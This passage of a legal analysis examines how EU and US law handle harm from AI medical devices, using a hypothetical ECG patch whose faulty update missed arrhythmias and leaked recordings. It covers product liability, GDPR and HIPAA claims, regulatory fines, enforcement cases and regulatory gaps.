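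Article 82 of the GDPR provides compensation for financial and non-financial harm. The claimant must prove an infringement, harm and a causal link between them. In Österreichische Post (C-300/21), the Court of Justice of the EU held that an infringement alone is not enough, but that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. The controller or processor can avoid paying only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

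This route works for the leak that accompanied the update and exposed the woman's recording. In a November 2024 case about leaked Facebook users' data (VI ZR 10/24), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that even a brief loss of control over personal data counts as harm. It suggested that about €100 in compensation could be appropriate in that case. Two weeks of heart data might justify more. All 1,200 Munich patients in the example have similar claims, so a consumer association could sue on their behalf under a German law that requires at least 50 affected consumers.

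The woman would struggle to get compensation for the stroke under the GDPR. She would have to link the stroke to an unlawful use of her data, such as a decision that breached Article 22. A software error during lawful processing does not normally breach the GDPR.

### The new product liability law and the products it covers

Her most promising claim for the stroke is against the maker. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's product liability rules of 1985. Under both, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was not negligent. The new directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on a device or on a remote server. It also covers digital services that a product cannot work without, and a recital lists health monitoring through a product's sensors as an example. The analysis on the maker's servers should therefore be covered, whether a court treats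 it as software or as part of the patch.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), a notice from the German parliament, dates the Bundestag's vote to 8 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law passed that month and applies from 9 December. Austria is late, as its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament when *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) was published on 4 December. Directives do not generally bind private companies until a state has adopted them, so patients in Austria may have to rely on the old law for longer than patients in Germany.

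The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction in the EU's Official Journal, fixed this date, which was off by a day in an early German version of the directive. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill, keeps the 1989 act in force for older products. That act does not mention software, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers programs sold without hardware. It would apply to a patch that the hospital bought in November 2026 and stored, while the new rules apply to the woman's patch from 2028. It is less clear which law covers a program that a company launched in 2025 and has updated ever since, because the bill does not settle whether an ordinary update makes it a new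 product.

The bill covers injury to body or health, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and the loss or corruption of private data. A leak copies data without destroying them, so the woman needs the GDPR to claim for the leak. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the German medical technology association BVMed, notes that the reform also abolishes the upper limits on liability.

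### When a missed diagnosis is a defect

Under section 7 of the bill, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that people may expect. The court considers all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable use and the effects of continued learning. For a product whose very purpose is to prevent harm, it also considers a failure to achieve that purpose. People detect atrial fibrillation largely to prevent strokes, so it would not be very convincing for the maker to reply that its brochure promises only to detect atrial fibrillation.

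A larger obstacle is that the brochure's sensitivity of 90% allows for one missed case in ten. A patient whose case the software missed in August 2028, before the update, probably has no claim, because the product was as safe as its instructions led doctors to expect. The woman has a stronger claim because the update reduced sensitivity to 60%. In 2015, the Court of Justice helped patients in such cases with a ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators (C-503/13 and C-504/13). It held that if a group of devices has an abnormally high risk of failure, every device in the group may count as defective, even if nobody has found a fault in the patient's own.

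The maker cannot avoid liability by proving that the patch was safe when it left the factory. Under sections 8 and 9 of the bill, a manufacturer that can still install updates remains responsible for defects those updates cause. It is also responsible if it fails to supply an update needed for safety, which could help patients harmed by gradual drift. However, a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. The maker can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence should fail here, since a test on recordings with known diagnoses would have revealed the fall in sensitivity.

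Other parties can also be liable as manufacturers. If the Munich hospital had substantially modified the software without the maker's consent, it would be liable as the manufacturer of the modified version, unless the defect lay in a part it had not changed. A hospital that builds its own arrhythmia detector is probably liable as its manufacturer, even though in-house devices like this fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. In Veedfald (C-203/99), the Court of Justice applied the 1985 directive to a Danish public hospital that had made a defective fluid for preserving a donor kidney and used it on its own patient.

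### Proving the defect and its link to the stroke

The woman has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link. The maker has most of the evidence, so section 19 of the bill lets the court order it to disclose relevant documents once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her stroke, the false all-clear and the cardiologist's later reading should be enough. Section 20 then helps with what she still cannot prove.

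| Situation | What the court accepts unless the maker refutes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker disobeys the disclosure order | Defect | It withholds the test results for the September update |
| The product breaches a binding safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | Defect | It released the update although sensitivity had fallen below the required limit |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury | Defect | Unlikely to help, because a false all-clear looks like a normal report |
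| The product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect | Causal link | A stroke after the software deleted irregular heartbeats |
| Proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can run the earlier version on her recording any more |

The second row connects her claim to the duties in earlier sections. A breach of the AI Act's testing rules can help her prove a defect, but only if those rules applied to her patch. Where legislators have postponed a duty or exempted a product, injured patients also lose a way to prove their case.

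The causal link has two parts, from the update to the missed diagnosis and from the missed diagnosis to the stroke. Of 100 patients with atrial fibrillation, the updated software misses 40, and the earlier version would have missed ten of those. The chance that the update caused a particular miss is therefore 30 out of 40, or 75%. In older trials, the anticoagulant warfarin prevented about 64% of strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. Without any further evidence, the chance that the update caused the woman's stroke is 0.75 × 0.64 = 48%, slightly less than even, which is why the presumptions matter.

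The maker can settle the first part by running the earlier version on her stored recording. If that version raises an alarm, the 75% becomes a near certainty and the overall figure rises to 64%. German courts normally require much stronger proof than that, so the presumption for typical injuries could decide the case. The maker's expert would try to rebut that presumption with the Danish trial of implanted monitors, in which earlier detection did not clearly reduce strokes. The expert could also argue that the woman's stroke came too soon for treatment to have begun. If the woman had to rely on the table's last row, she would need to show that a link was "likely", which the bill does not define as a percentage.

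German industry opposed these rules. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, the engineering associations ZVEI and VDMA feared having to reveal source code and design data. The chambers of commerce and the German Bar Association objected to what they saw as a reversal of the burden of proof, and medical technology manufacturers warned of a wave of lawsuits. The concern about secrets is weaker in a case like this one because the court may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure and can keep trade secrets confidential, and the woman needs two test runs rather than the code. The burden of proof is a more serious concern for makers, since a company that has lost its old versions may be unable to refute a presumption.

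A patient has three years to bring a claim, starting when she knew or should have known of the defect, the harm and the responsible company. Claims normally expire ten years after the maker placed the product on the market, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. A term in the hospital's purchase contract cannot reduce her rights, and a mistake by the hospital does not reduce what the maker owes her.

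### Claims against the hospital and the withdrawn AI liability directive

The hospital is liable only if its staff were at fault, unless it counts as a manufacturer. A cardiologist who relied on a certified device for a patient without symptoms probably met the expected standard of care. The result could differ if the woman had complained of palpitations and the doctor ordered no further test because the patch had found nothing. Under section 630h of the Civil Code, a court presumes that a grossly negligent error caused the injury if the error was generally capable of causing it. Under the same section, a court presumes an error if the harm came from a risk that the hospital could fully control, and courts have applied this rule to faulty equipment. A hospital cannot fully control software on another company's servers, so the woman could not count on this second presumption.

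Patients in Germany can get a first opinion on a suspected treatment error without suing. The medical associations run boards that assess these cases free of charge to patients, and statutory health insurers help their members obtain expert reports. If the device authority believes that a device caused harm, Article 10(14) of the MDR also requires it to help a potentially injured patient, on request, obtain information from the manufacturer.

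The European Commission also planned to make fault-based claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a party's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Patients can therefore use the EU's rules on disclosure and presumptions against a manufacturer, but must rely on national law against a hospital that chose the wrong patients for the patch or ignored its alarms.

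### What the Ohio patient can find out

The man in Ohio can get a copy of his records under HIPAA. The hospital must provide it within 30 days, which it can extend once by another 30, and may charge a reasonable fee based on its costs. The right covers records used to make decisions about him, even if the maker stores them for the hospital. These should include the trace and the report, but might not include the confidence score if nobody at the hospital saw or used it.

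HIPAA gives patients no right to an explanation, to refuse automated diagnosis or to have their data erased. They can ask a hospital for a list of its disclosures of their data over the past six years, but the list omits disclosures for treatment and disclosures of limited data sets or de-identified data. A patient could therefore discover that researchers received their records under a waiver, but not that a company trained a product on a de-identified copy.

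If the hospital refuses access, or if he objects to the leak, he can complain to the Office for Civil Rights within 180 days of learning of the problem. The office can require changes and impose penalties, but it does not compensate him, and he cannot sue under HIPAA. Ohio law provides a partial substitute. In Biddle v. Warren General Hospital (1999), the state's Supreme Court allowed patients to sue hospitals and doctors who disclose medical information without authorisation, and in 2020 it confirmed that HIPAA does not displace such claims. This remedy fits deliberate disclosure by a hospital better than a leak caused by a vendor choosing the wrong server setting.

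### Malpractice and product liability in Ohio

To win a malpractice case, the man must prove that a doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this more likely than not caused his stroke. He needs a medical expert to support the claim and normally has only one year to bring it. Ohio limits compensation for pain and suffering, except in wrongful death cases, but does not limit compensation for lost earnings or medical costs.

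Courts have little experience with the main question, whether a reasonable doctor would have trusted the software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in invented cases. When an AI system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. The cases concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, and real jurors hear expert witnesses. But if jurors reacted the same way to an all-clear, the man would find it hard to blame his cardiologist. He might have a stronger argument that the hospital never checked the software after buying it, but it is unclear whether the law requires such checks.

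A product liability claim does not depend on whether the doctor was at fault. Under Ohio law, a product is defective if it does not match what its manufacturer expressly stated about its quality or safety. If the manufacturer promised 90% sensitivity in a brochure, the brochure would therefore be useful evidence if the man or his doctor had relied on it. American pre-trial discovery also generally gives him broader access to the manufacturer's documents than a German court would order.

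Federal device law may block the claim, depending on how the product reached the market. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that would impose different or additional safety requirements. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), it allowed such claims against a device cleared through the 510(k) procedure, because that review mainly compares the device with an older one. The FDA cleared the patch through 510(k), so the man can probably sue. A patient injured by a riskier device with premarket approval would usually have to show that the maker had broken a federal requirement that state law also imposes.

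State law also makes claims over software harder. Ohio's product liability statute defines a product as tangible personal property, which excludes a diagnostic program on a remote server. The man's lawyer would argue that the patch and its software are one product that failed as a whole. A patient whose hospital had bought only the program, to analyse recordings from another company's monitor, could not make that argument and might have to prove that the developer was negligent.

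## Checking compliance and imposing penalties

Patients can sue only after an injury or a leak, but authorities can inspect the maker of the ECG patch and its customers before anyone is harmed. These powers differ widely from one authority to another.

| Authority | What it can demand | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (GDPR) | Any information it needs, all personal data, entry to premises | Correction, a ban on processing, deletion, a stop to transfers abroad |
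| Office for Civil Rights (HIPAA) | Records, policies and, by subpoena, testimony | Penalties; in practice mostly settlements with a corrective action plan |
| Device authority (MDR and IVDR; normally also the AI Act) | Documents, samples, unannounced inspections; under the AI Act also logs, data sets and sometimes source code | Correction, withdrawal, recall |
| Notified body | Technical files, yearly audits and unannounced ones at least every five years | Suspension or withdrawal of its certificate, but no fines |
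| Data Act authority | Information from data holders and users | An end to the infringement, including the release of data |
| FDA | Records and access to factories | Recall; it can also ask a court to seize products |

The AI Act will give device authorities much deeper access to software. Under Article 74, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, they can see the maker's full documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other tests have not settled the question. An inspector who doubted the patch's sensitivity would therefore first run other ECGs through the software. This order makes sense because an inspector can learn little about a neural network's accuracy from its code without the parameters it learned in training.

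An authority that finds a breach of the AI Act can set a deadline of at most 15 working days for correcting, withdrawing or recalling the system. If the maker does nothing, the authority can ban the system from its national market. For medical devices, however, the MDR procedure replaces this one where it has the same objective and protects people equally well. The MDR procedure should therefore cover missed arrhythmias, but it is less clear which procedure covers a fault that violates privacy without endangering health.

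Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have more limited access. Article 77 lets them obtain documents on the systems listed in Annex III and ask for technical tests. They could use these powers to examine triage software for discrimination, but not to examine the patch.

### How high the fines can go

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; €10 million or 2% for some breaches, including poor security |
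| AI Act | €35 million or 7% for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most duties; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority or notified body; whichever is higher |
| Data Act | Set by each member state; data protection authorities can go up to the GDPR's maximum for matters within their remit |
| HIPAA | Just over $2 million a year for repeated violations of one provision, and less for less culpable organisations |
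| MDR and IVDR | Set by each member state; €30,000 for an administrative offence in Germany, where serious breaches are crimes |

Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the AI Act's two amounts instead of the higher. The AI Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, except for fines over banned practices. The GDPR has no such rule.

The faulty update of September 2028 missed arrhythmias and leaked recordings. If the patch's maker has 200 employees and a turnover of €40 million, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be 3% of turnover, or €1.2 million. The GDPR's maximum for the poor security alone would be €10 million, so a small maker risks a much larger fine for the leak than for the missed arrhythmias. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the AI Act's maximum would be the higher of the two, at €30 million compared with €20 million under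 the GDPR. Both laws require proportionate fines, and authorities applying the AI Act must consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct.

The AI Act's list of duties that carry the €15 million maximum includes the hospital's duties under Article 26 but not the fundamental rights assessment under Article 27, and it does not name incident reporting under Article 73. Member states have to set their own penalties for the two omitted duties. They also decide whether authorities can fine public bodies under the AI Act and the GDPR. German law generally exempts public bodies from GDPR fines unless they compete with businesses, so whether a public hospital faces a fine can depend on which of its activities caused the breach.

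### Why the AI Office does not supervise medical devices

The AI Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but Article 75 excludes systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A chatbot company that used its own model for a hospital booking assistant would answer to the AI Office for that system, but it would answer to the national device authority if it used the same model in an ECG reader sold as a medical device.

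The recitals of the AI Omnibus justify the exception by pointing to areas that already have sectoral supervision. Device authorities know how to judge clinical evidence and already receive injury reports, so it makes sense for them to supervise the whole product. But few of them have experience with large language models, and a fault in the ECG reader might come from the underlying model, which the AI Office supervises. A national authority that cannot get information about the model can ask the AI Office for help, and the office must respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant.

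Companies supervised by the AI Office also face some tougher rules. The office can fine them for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including provisions not listed in Article 99. It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It must also publish its infringement decisions, which the Act does not require device authorities to do.

### European cases over patient data

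The best-known early case involved the Royal Free, a London hospital trust that gave Google DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an alert system for acute kidney injury. The system used a standard NHS formula rather than machine learning. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, found among other failings that the trust had not adequately informed patients, according to the ICO announcement reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017).

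The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000, or about 31 pence per patient, according to SecurityWeek. Instead, the trust promised to establish a legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The law then in force allowed fines only for breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and A&O Shearman doubts in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* that this breach qualified. The GDPR has no such threshold. The ICO imposed no requirements on DeepMind, because the trust was the controller. The GDPR lets authorities fine processors directly.

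In 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the laboratory software firm Dedalus Biologie €1.5 million, mainly for poor security, after a leak of data on nearly 500,000 people (Dissent (2022), in *Health data leak*). The fine was about €3 per person affected. Dedalus was a processor, like the patch's maker when it reads recordings for the Munich hospital.

In 2024 the CNIL fined Cegedim Santé, which supplies software to medical practices, €800,000. According to the EDPB's *Commercial prospecting*, the company had passed on health data for studies and statistics without authorisation. It had treated the data as anonymous, but they were only pseudonymised. Taylor Wessing reports a second breach, in which the software automatically collected certain data whenever doctors consulted them. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that in February 2026 France's highest administrative court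 rejected appeals by Cegedim Santé and two related companies, whose fines totalled €1.8 million. The €800,000 fine alone is unusually high for health care, ranking 12th among the 272 fines in that sector, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *CEGEDIM SANTÉ*.

In May 2026, the CNIL fined the French subsidiary of IQVIA, a health data company, €5 million. According to the CNIL's *Health data* (2026), the company held data from about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors. IQVIA argued, citing EDPS v SRB, that these data were anonymous in its hands. The CNIL disagreed because each patient had a unique identifier, the records were very detailed, and IQVIA could combine them with public information to identify people.

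The decision limits how far the patch's maker can rely on the same judgment. A single ECG with an age group and a diagnosis reveals much less about a patient than years of prescriptions do. But if the maker used a code for each patient to add later strokes, medicines and hospital stays, its archive would start to resemble IQVIA's.

IQVIA had also left it to pharmacists to inform patients. Inspectors visited four pharmacies and found that none had done so, and the CNIL held IQVIA responsible as the controller. A maker that relies on hospitals to inform patients should therefore check that they do. The fine came to at most 25 cents for each of the tens of millions of people affected, so the orders that accompanied it may matter more. IQVIA has six months to correct the information given to patients and let people object effectively. If it misses that deadline, it must pay €10,000 for each day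 of delay.

### American settlements over missing risk analyses

The Office for Civil Rights has concentrated on organisations that never properly analysed their security risks. By June 2026 it had taken 14 actions in a special initiative on the duty to analyse these risks. The table covers five settlements that HHS announced in April and June. Each followed a ransomware attack, and the office found no adequate risk analysis in any of the five cases.

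| Organisation | People affected | Payment | Payment per person | Time from first breach report to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Imaging, a medical imaging provider | 244,813 | $375,000 | $1.53 | 5 years 11 months |
| Consociate, a benefits administrator | 136,539 | $225,000 | $1.65 | 4 years 5 months |
| Regional Women's Health Group | 37,989 | $320,000 | $8.42 | 5 years 4 months |
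| Spencer Gifts health plan | 10,023 | $450,000 | $44.90 | 4 years 5 months |
| Star Group health plan | 9,316 | $245,000 | $26.30 | 4 years 6 months |

The payments bear little relation to the number of people affected. On average, they came almost five years after the breach reports. If an investigation of the patch took as long, a maker that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months would have deleted them years before it ended.

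Consociate was a business associate, the same role the patch's maker has for the Ohio hospital. The office also settled with another business associate, the software firm MMG Fusion, in March 2026.

Later settlements followed the same pattern. The hospital group OSF Healthcare paid $552,250 over a ransomware breach (Jaeger, 2026, *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach*). In October, Lehigh Valley Health Network paid $800,000 over a 2023 attack in which criminals published clinical photographs of patients. Fisher (2026), in *Ransomware Fallout*, calls this a relatively light penalty and notes that the network had already agreed to pay $65 million to settle a class action. The patients' lawsuit cost the network about 81 times as much as the regulator's case.

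Settlements with state attorneys general can also cost more than those with the federal office. *Pediatric health network, vendor to pay New York $2.1 million* (2026) reports that, that same month, a children's health network and its security vendor agreed to pay New York $2.1 million and Connecticut $540,000 over a 2024 breach. By contrast, Fisher (2026) found in *Record Access Remains an Issue* that federal settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half.

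### Cases about accuracy

Texas brought the clearest case over how well a medical AI product works. Pieces Technologies sold software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, claiming in effect that its summaries almost never contained a seriously wrong statement. The attorney general found such figures "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

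A rate that low is hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. The result also depends on what counts as severe, and Pieces said the industry still lacked a system for classifying these errors.

The September 2024 settlement included no fine. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance, how customers should use them and what harm they could cause. These obligations end after five years. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Texas relied on its law against deceptive trade practices rather than on any rule about medical AI. Kelley Drye suggests that businesses use the settlement's terms as questions when they vet AI vendors. For example, the Ohio hospital could ask the patch's maker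 which recordings it excluded before calculating the patch's 90% sensitivity.

The FDA has also acted over performance. In May 2023 it sent a warning letter to iRhythm, which makes a wearable ECG patch. The agency objected that the company had marketed its Zio AT monitor for high-risk patients without clearance for that use, and had not adequately warned users that the monitor stopped transmitting heart rhythms once it reached a limit. In February 2025 the FDA warned Exer Labs, whose AI analyses patients' movements, for selling its software for diagnosis without clearance. The letter also concerned missing quality procedures, but not measured errors. Warning letters carry no fine, but a company that ignores one risks seizure of its products or a court order.

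These cases are exceptions. The fines and payments in France and the United States were for poor security, unlawful use of data or failure to inform people, while neither Pieces nor iRhythm was fined over performance. Even a case about a predictive algorithm can be decided on data protection grounds alone. In 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined three local health authorities €55,000 each for ranking patients by their risk of COVID-19 complications without a legal basis. It did not object to the quality of the predictions.

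Part of the imbalance comes from the law. The AI Act's performance duties do not yet apply to devices, and the GDPR and HIPAA contain no such duties. Organisations must also report data breaches, but often do not have to report a loss of accuracy. However, published penalties probably exaggerate the imbalance, because a device authority or notified body may make a manufacturer correct its software without a fine or a press release, and such cases rarely appear in public lists.

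### Whether authorities and notified bodies are ready

The original AI Act required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and several missed the deadline. For devices, the Act reduces the problem by relying on existing authorities, but these need staff who can inspect training sets as well as factories. In Germany, the states inspect manufacturers while a federal agency evaluates incident reports, so many offices need this expertise. The Act requires adequate staff and money but doesn't specify how much of either. The AI Omnibus likewise calls for enough permanent specialists at the AI Office, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

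Notified bodies for medical devices face an earlier deadline, because their temporary permission to assess high-risk AI ends in January 2028. Roughly 50 are designated under the MDR and far fewer under the IVDR, and certifying a device often takes 13 to 18 months. To have its certificate by August 2028, the patch's maker would need to apply between February and July 2027, so the review could still be under way when the permission ends.

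To speed up designation, the AI Omnibus provides for a single application under the AI Act and device law, where device law has a procedure for it. Its recitals state that notified bodies can apply at any time, but do not cover what happens to unfinished reviews if a body has no designation by then. The maker should ask for a commitment on this before signing a contract, because changing notified bodies partway through could mean repeating much of the assessment.

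## Finding the products, periods and harms that the duties miss

An inspector can act only on duties that apply to the product, and many AI products used in medicine fall outside at least one of the laws. The answers to four questions show which duties do not apply.

| Question | What to check | Answers that release a product from duties |
|---|---|---|
| When did it go on the market? | Date of first sale or use in the EU; design changes since then | A device from before 2 August 2028 without a significant design change |
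| What is it for? | Label, instructions, advertising, technical documentation | No medical purpose, or a medical purpose in MDR class I |
| Who made it, and for whom? | Whether the maker supplies it to anyone else | A hospital's own use; scientific research only |
| Where do its data come from? | Who collected them, and for whom | In the United States, a company outside HIPAA, or de-identified records |

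A product that one law doesn't cover is usually covered by another. The joggers' pulse counter is not a medical device, but in Munich the GDPR and the Data Act still cover its data. A product can pass all four questions and still cause a harm that no duty addresses. Naming a specific harm and looking for the article that someone would have breached helps to find these gaps. For the Munich woman whose atrial fibrillation the software missed, there are articles on testing, but no article in the AI Act entitles her to an explanation.

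### Date: older products

Article 111(2) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For medical devices, those duties begin on 2 August 2028. Only the Act's bans apply to systems regardless of when they reached the market.

It is unclear whether the exemption applies to each unit or to the whole model. The MDCG reads it as applying to each unit, so it would soon run out for disposable patches but could last a decade for a scanner. The Commission took the opposite view in a recital to its AI Omnibus proposal of November 2025. Under that recital, one unit lawfully on the market before the date would exempt later units of the same type and model as long as the design stayed the same, so the maker could keep selling its old design indefinitely. The article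 refers only to "systems", which fits either reading, so the maker would be wise to plan for the stricter, per-unit one.

The Act does not define a significant design change either. One of its recitals equates the term with a substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the first conformity assessment. But a patch certified in 2027 will have been assessed only under the MDR. If the exclusion covers a retraining plan approved in that assessment, the maker could retrain the software every year and never come under the AI Act's high-risk duties. If it doesn't, the first retraining after August 2028 could trigger all those duties at once, which would discourage some makers from retraining.

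Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. A city-owned hospital might dispute that it is a public authority, because Article 27 uses a different term, "bodies governed by public law", for the hospitals that must assess effects on fundamental rights. If the Munich hospital is a public authority, it and the maker have until 2030 to make an old version comply. A private clinic could use an old version designed for private clinics, which would have no such deadline.

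Device law has a similar gap. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the MDR's transition periods for older devices end on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the risk class. Some diagnostic software that manufacturers self-certified under the previous directive can therefore stay on sale until the end of 2028 without a notified body's certificate, provided the manufacturer applied for one by May 2024 and has not changed the design significantly. These products also carry a CE marking, so a hospital should ask to see the MDR certificate.

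### Purpose: chatbots, documentation tools and low-class software

The AI Act and the MDR both rely on the maker's stated purpose. In Brain Products (C-219/11), the EU Court of Justice held in 2012 that a system for recording brain activity was not a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical use.

Providers of general chatbots benefit from this rule. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and said its new health feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot with that stated purpose is probably neither a medical device nor a high-risk AI system. Its provider must still tell users that they are dealing with AI, and the developer of the underlying model has separate duties, but the AI Act sets no standard for the chatbot's answers to health questions, such as those about chest pain. The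 Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse only for systems that are already high-risk.

A disclaimer in the terms of service has limits because a company's advertising also counts. Promoting a chatbot's skill at reading ECGs, for example, would undermine the disclaimer.

The device rules would add most by requiring tests with real users. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) gave 1,298 British adults invented medical cases. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group without them. The models dated from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Still, a maker that tested only the model would have missed the problem. Some American states regulate particular uses instead. In August 2025, for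 example, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy.

Documentation tools record a consultation and write the medical note. The MDCG does not treat software that only stores or transmits information as a device, so a tool that only transcribes is probably not a device. A tool that also suggests a diagnosis probably is. Tools that summarize fall in between, because what they leave out can influence treatment. In the United States, federal law excludes administrative support software from the definition of a device.

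The GDPR and HIPAA protect the recording, since the vendor handles it for the hospital, but they don't require anyone to test whether the note is right. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts by OpenAI's Whisper software contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. The recordings were interviews rather than consultations. In a clinic, a similar error could make a false all-clear from the ECG patch harder to catch. If a patient reports palpitations but the note records none, the cardiologist loses the best reason to doubt the patch's result.

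Some software with a medical purpose remains in class I under the MDR. The MDCG's example is an app that calculates fertile days for people who want to conceive. The manufacturer certifies such an app without outside assessment, so it is not high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission wants to change the classification rules so that more software falls into lower classes. A program that moved from class IIa to class I would no longer be high-risk, even if the AI Act stayed the same.

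### Maker: hospital-built tools and research systems

If the Munich hospital writes its own arrhythmia detector, Article 5(5) of the MDR requires it to meet the general safety and performance requirements, work under a quality management system, publish a declaration and review its experience with the tool. The hospital must also justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs. No notified body checks any of this before the hospital uses the detector.

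Under Article 3(11) of the AI Act, supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service, so the hospital can be a provider without selling anything. Annex III lists emergency triage, so triage software that the hospital wrote for its own emergency department should be high-risk from December 2027, but its arrhythmia detector would not be.

The Commission's reform would loosen the in-house rules. A hospital could transfer a device to another health institution if this served public health or patients' health or safety. If an equivalent product came onto the market, the hospital would keep the exemption for a long transition period. Laboratory tests would no longer have to meet the condition that no equivalent product exists. These changes would help patients with rare diseases, for whom companies often make nothing. They would also weaken the main argument for the exemption,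 that one hospital's mistake stays in that hospital. If ten hospitals adopted the detector, an undiscovered fault would affect the patients of all ten, and there would still be no outside check of the detector before use.

In the United States, the 510(k) procedure applies to devices intended for commercial distribution, so a model that the Ohio hospital builds only for its own patients will usually not go through it. The duty to make reasonable efforts against discrimination covers both in-house and purchased tools. In March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated laboratories' own tests as medical devices.

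The AI Act excludes research done before a product goes on the market, and Article 2(6) also excludes finished systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Under this exclusion, a university team could run a new detector silently on stored recordings and compare its labels with the diagnoses. If the team showed those labels to the doctors treating the patients, research would no longer be the detector's only purpose, and the MDR's rules on clinical investigations could apply. The same is true if the hospital keeps using the detector after the study ends. The GDPR covers the patients' data throughout.

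### Source: health data outside HIPAA

If the man in Ohio had bought a heart monitor online instead of getting the patch from his hospital, HIPAA would probably not cover his recordings. The company could train a model on them if its privacy policy and the other applicable laws allowed it. In Munich, the GDPR would treat the same recordings as health data and protect them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, fills part of this gap. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many companies outside HIPAA to tell users and the FTC about breaches, which include both hacks and sharing data without the user's authorisation. In 2023, in the first case under the rule, the FTC obtained $1.5 million from GoodRx, a drug discount service that had shared users' health information with advertising companies. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to make clear that it covers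 health apps.

The FTC can also require a company to delete a trained model, a remedy HIPAA does not provide. In 2022 it settled with WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children and collected their data without proper parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

False claims about accuracy fall under the FTC's general power against deceptive practices. Aura Labs marketed Instant Blood Pressure, a phone app, as a way to measure blood pressure without a cuff. Researchers tested it in 2016 and found that it gave reassuring results to 78% of people whose pressure was in the hypertensive range. The FTC settled with Aura Labs that December but suspended the judgment of about $600,000 because the company could not pay. By then, the app had been off the market for more than a year.

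State laws add rights for some users. Under Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, a company needs consent to collect health data beyond what the requested service needs, and a separate signed authorisation to sell health data. People can demand that a company delete their data and can sue over violations. The law protects Washington residents and people whose data a company collects there, so the man in Ohio could not normally rely on it. Neither this law nor the FTC's breach rule requires a company to test its product before sale.

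### Two ways to reduce the overlap with device law

Device makers want a much larger exception than any of these. Legislators have adopted a narrow version and are debating a broad one.

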